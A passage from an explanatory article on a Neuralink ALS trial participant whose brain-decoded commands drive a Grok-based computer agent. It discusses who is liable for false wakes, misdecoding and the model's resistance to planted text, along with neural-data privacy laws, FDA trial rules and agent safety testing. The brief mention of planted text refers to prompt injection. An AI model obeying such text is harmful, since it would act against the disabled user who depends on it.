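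Which company is responsible should depend on what failed. Neuralink controls the decoder and the wake phrase, so it is best placed to prevent false wakes and misdecoded tasks. Grok's maker controls how well the model resists planted text. Choosing the wrong Anna could be the fault of the model or of the program that Neuralink's engineers wrote around it. Without a log, each company could blame the other, and the user would have to prove what he had imagined saying. The log would need to include the decoder's rejected candidates as well as its final text, because a wrong word that narrowly beat the right one suggests that the system should have asked the user to confirm.

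A user who approved a clear description of the action should bear more of the responsibility. It would be unfair to hold him equally responsible for an action that went ahead because a three-second countdown ran out, since he may have been trying to object.

### Where the decoded words go

If Grok runs on its maker's servers, the maker receives at least the text of each command. It may also receive screenshots and whatever the agent reads while doing the task. After a false wake, it could receive words that the user was only thinking.

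Chu (2026) reports in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that xAI, the company that would hold this data, became SpaceXAI after its merger with SpaceX, and that Musk announced in October that it would become SpaceXSI. The "SpaceXSI" in 凤凰网's account is therefore the new name, not a misprint.

According to SpaceXAI's model card for Grok 4.6, use of the model falls under either consumer or enterprise terms. Under its 2025 terms, xAI could train models on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, but it promised not to train on business customers' data without permission. Neuralink could easily have used a business account, but it has not disclosed which terms covered Shock's commands.

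How Neuralink handles the brain recordings depends mainly on the consent form Shock signed for the trial. Such forms are usually confidential. None of the press accounts reports whether his form covers sending decoded text or pictures of his screen to another company.

Colorado and California passed laws specifically protecting neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's definition covers information generated by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, which clearly includes spike counts. Colorado's law is narrower and applies only when a company uses or intends to use the data to identify someone.

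These laws probably give Shock little protection at present. California and Colorado both exempt data collected in clinical trials that follow the federal rules for protecting participants. VOICE's American site is in Texas, whose general privacy law doesn't list neural data among its sensitive categories. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals and insurers, and to an AI company only if it handles patient data for them.

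It is also unclear whether "open YouTube" is still neural data once it has become text. California's wording could cover it because a measurement of brain activity generated it. A company could argue that it received an ordinary typed request and could not recover any brain activity from the text. The question matters more for commands than for most data, because the text reveals what the person wanted, while the spike counts are meaningless without the person's decoder.

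### New software in an old trial

Under the FDA's rules for device trials, Neuralink normally needs approval before changing its investigational implant or the study plan. It can make some changes without prior approval if they respond to information gathered during the trial and don't significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation, but it must notify the FDA within five working days. The ethics board that oversees the study must also approve changes that affect participants' rights, safety or welfare.

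How to classify the Grok agent is debatable, but the better reading is that it mainly changes what the participant has to consent to, and hardly changes the device. Neuralink could argue that the implant and decoder work as before and that the agent is ordinary software on Shock's own computer, receiving text as it would from a keyboard. However, the system can now send messages and spend money without the user choosing each step, and someone who agreed to test a speech device may not have expected that risk. Neuralink has not disclosed how it classified the prototype or whether the ethics board reviewed it.

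The trial's main measure, adverse events from the device or the surgery, wouldn't reveal much about the agent either. It counts infections but almost certainly not an email sent to the wrong person, so the study could report an excellent safety record even if the agent made mistakes every day. Neuralink would have to track those mistakes separately.

### Three days at the dining table

The case for building prototypes quickly with someone like Shock is strong. Most people with ALS live two to five years after their first symptoms, so a feature that takes three years will come too late for many of them. Shock already has the implant, so he can try new software on his computer without more surgery. Opening YouTube carried very little risk, so waiting for polished software would have delayed the couple's feedback without making him noticeably safer.

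Caution matters more as the agent gains access to more of Shock's life. He depends on Neuralink for the system that lets him speak, which may make it hard for him to refuse an experiment or complain about one. His consent also doesn't cover the friends whose messages appear in a screenshot. The engineers were changing the software he talks with, so a bug in a new feature could leave him unable to speak until they fixed it. Keeping the agent in a separate program, with a working version of Bloom always available, would reduce that danger with little extra work.

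Engineers can work quickly while the agent can only take actions that are easy to reverse. Before the agent gets access to email or a bank account, they should measure how often it does something harmful. If 300 varied commands caused no serious mistake, the true rate of such mistakes would very likely be below 1 percent. At 20 commands a day, that test would take 15 days.
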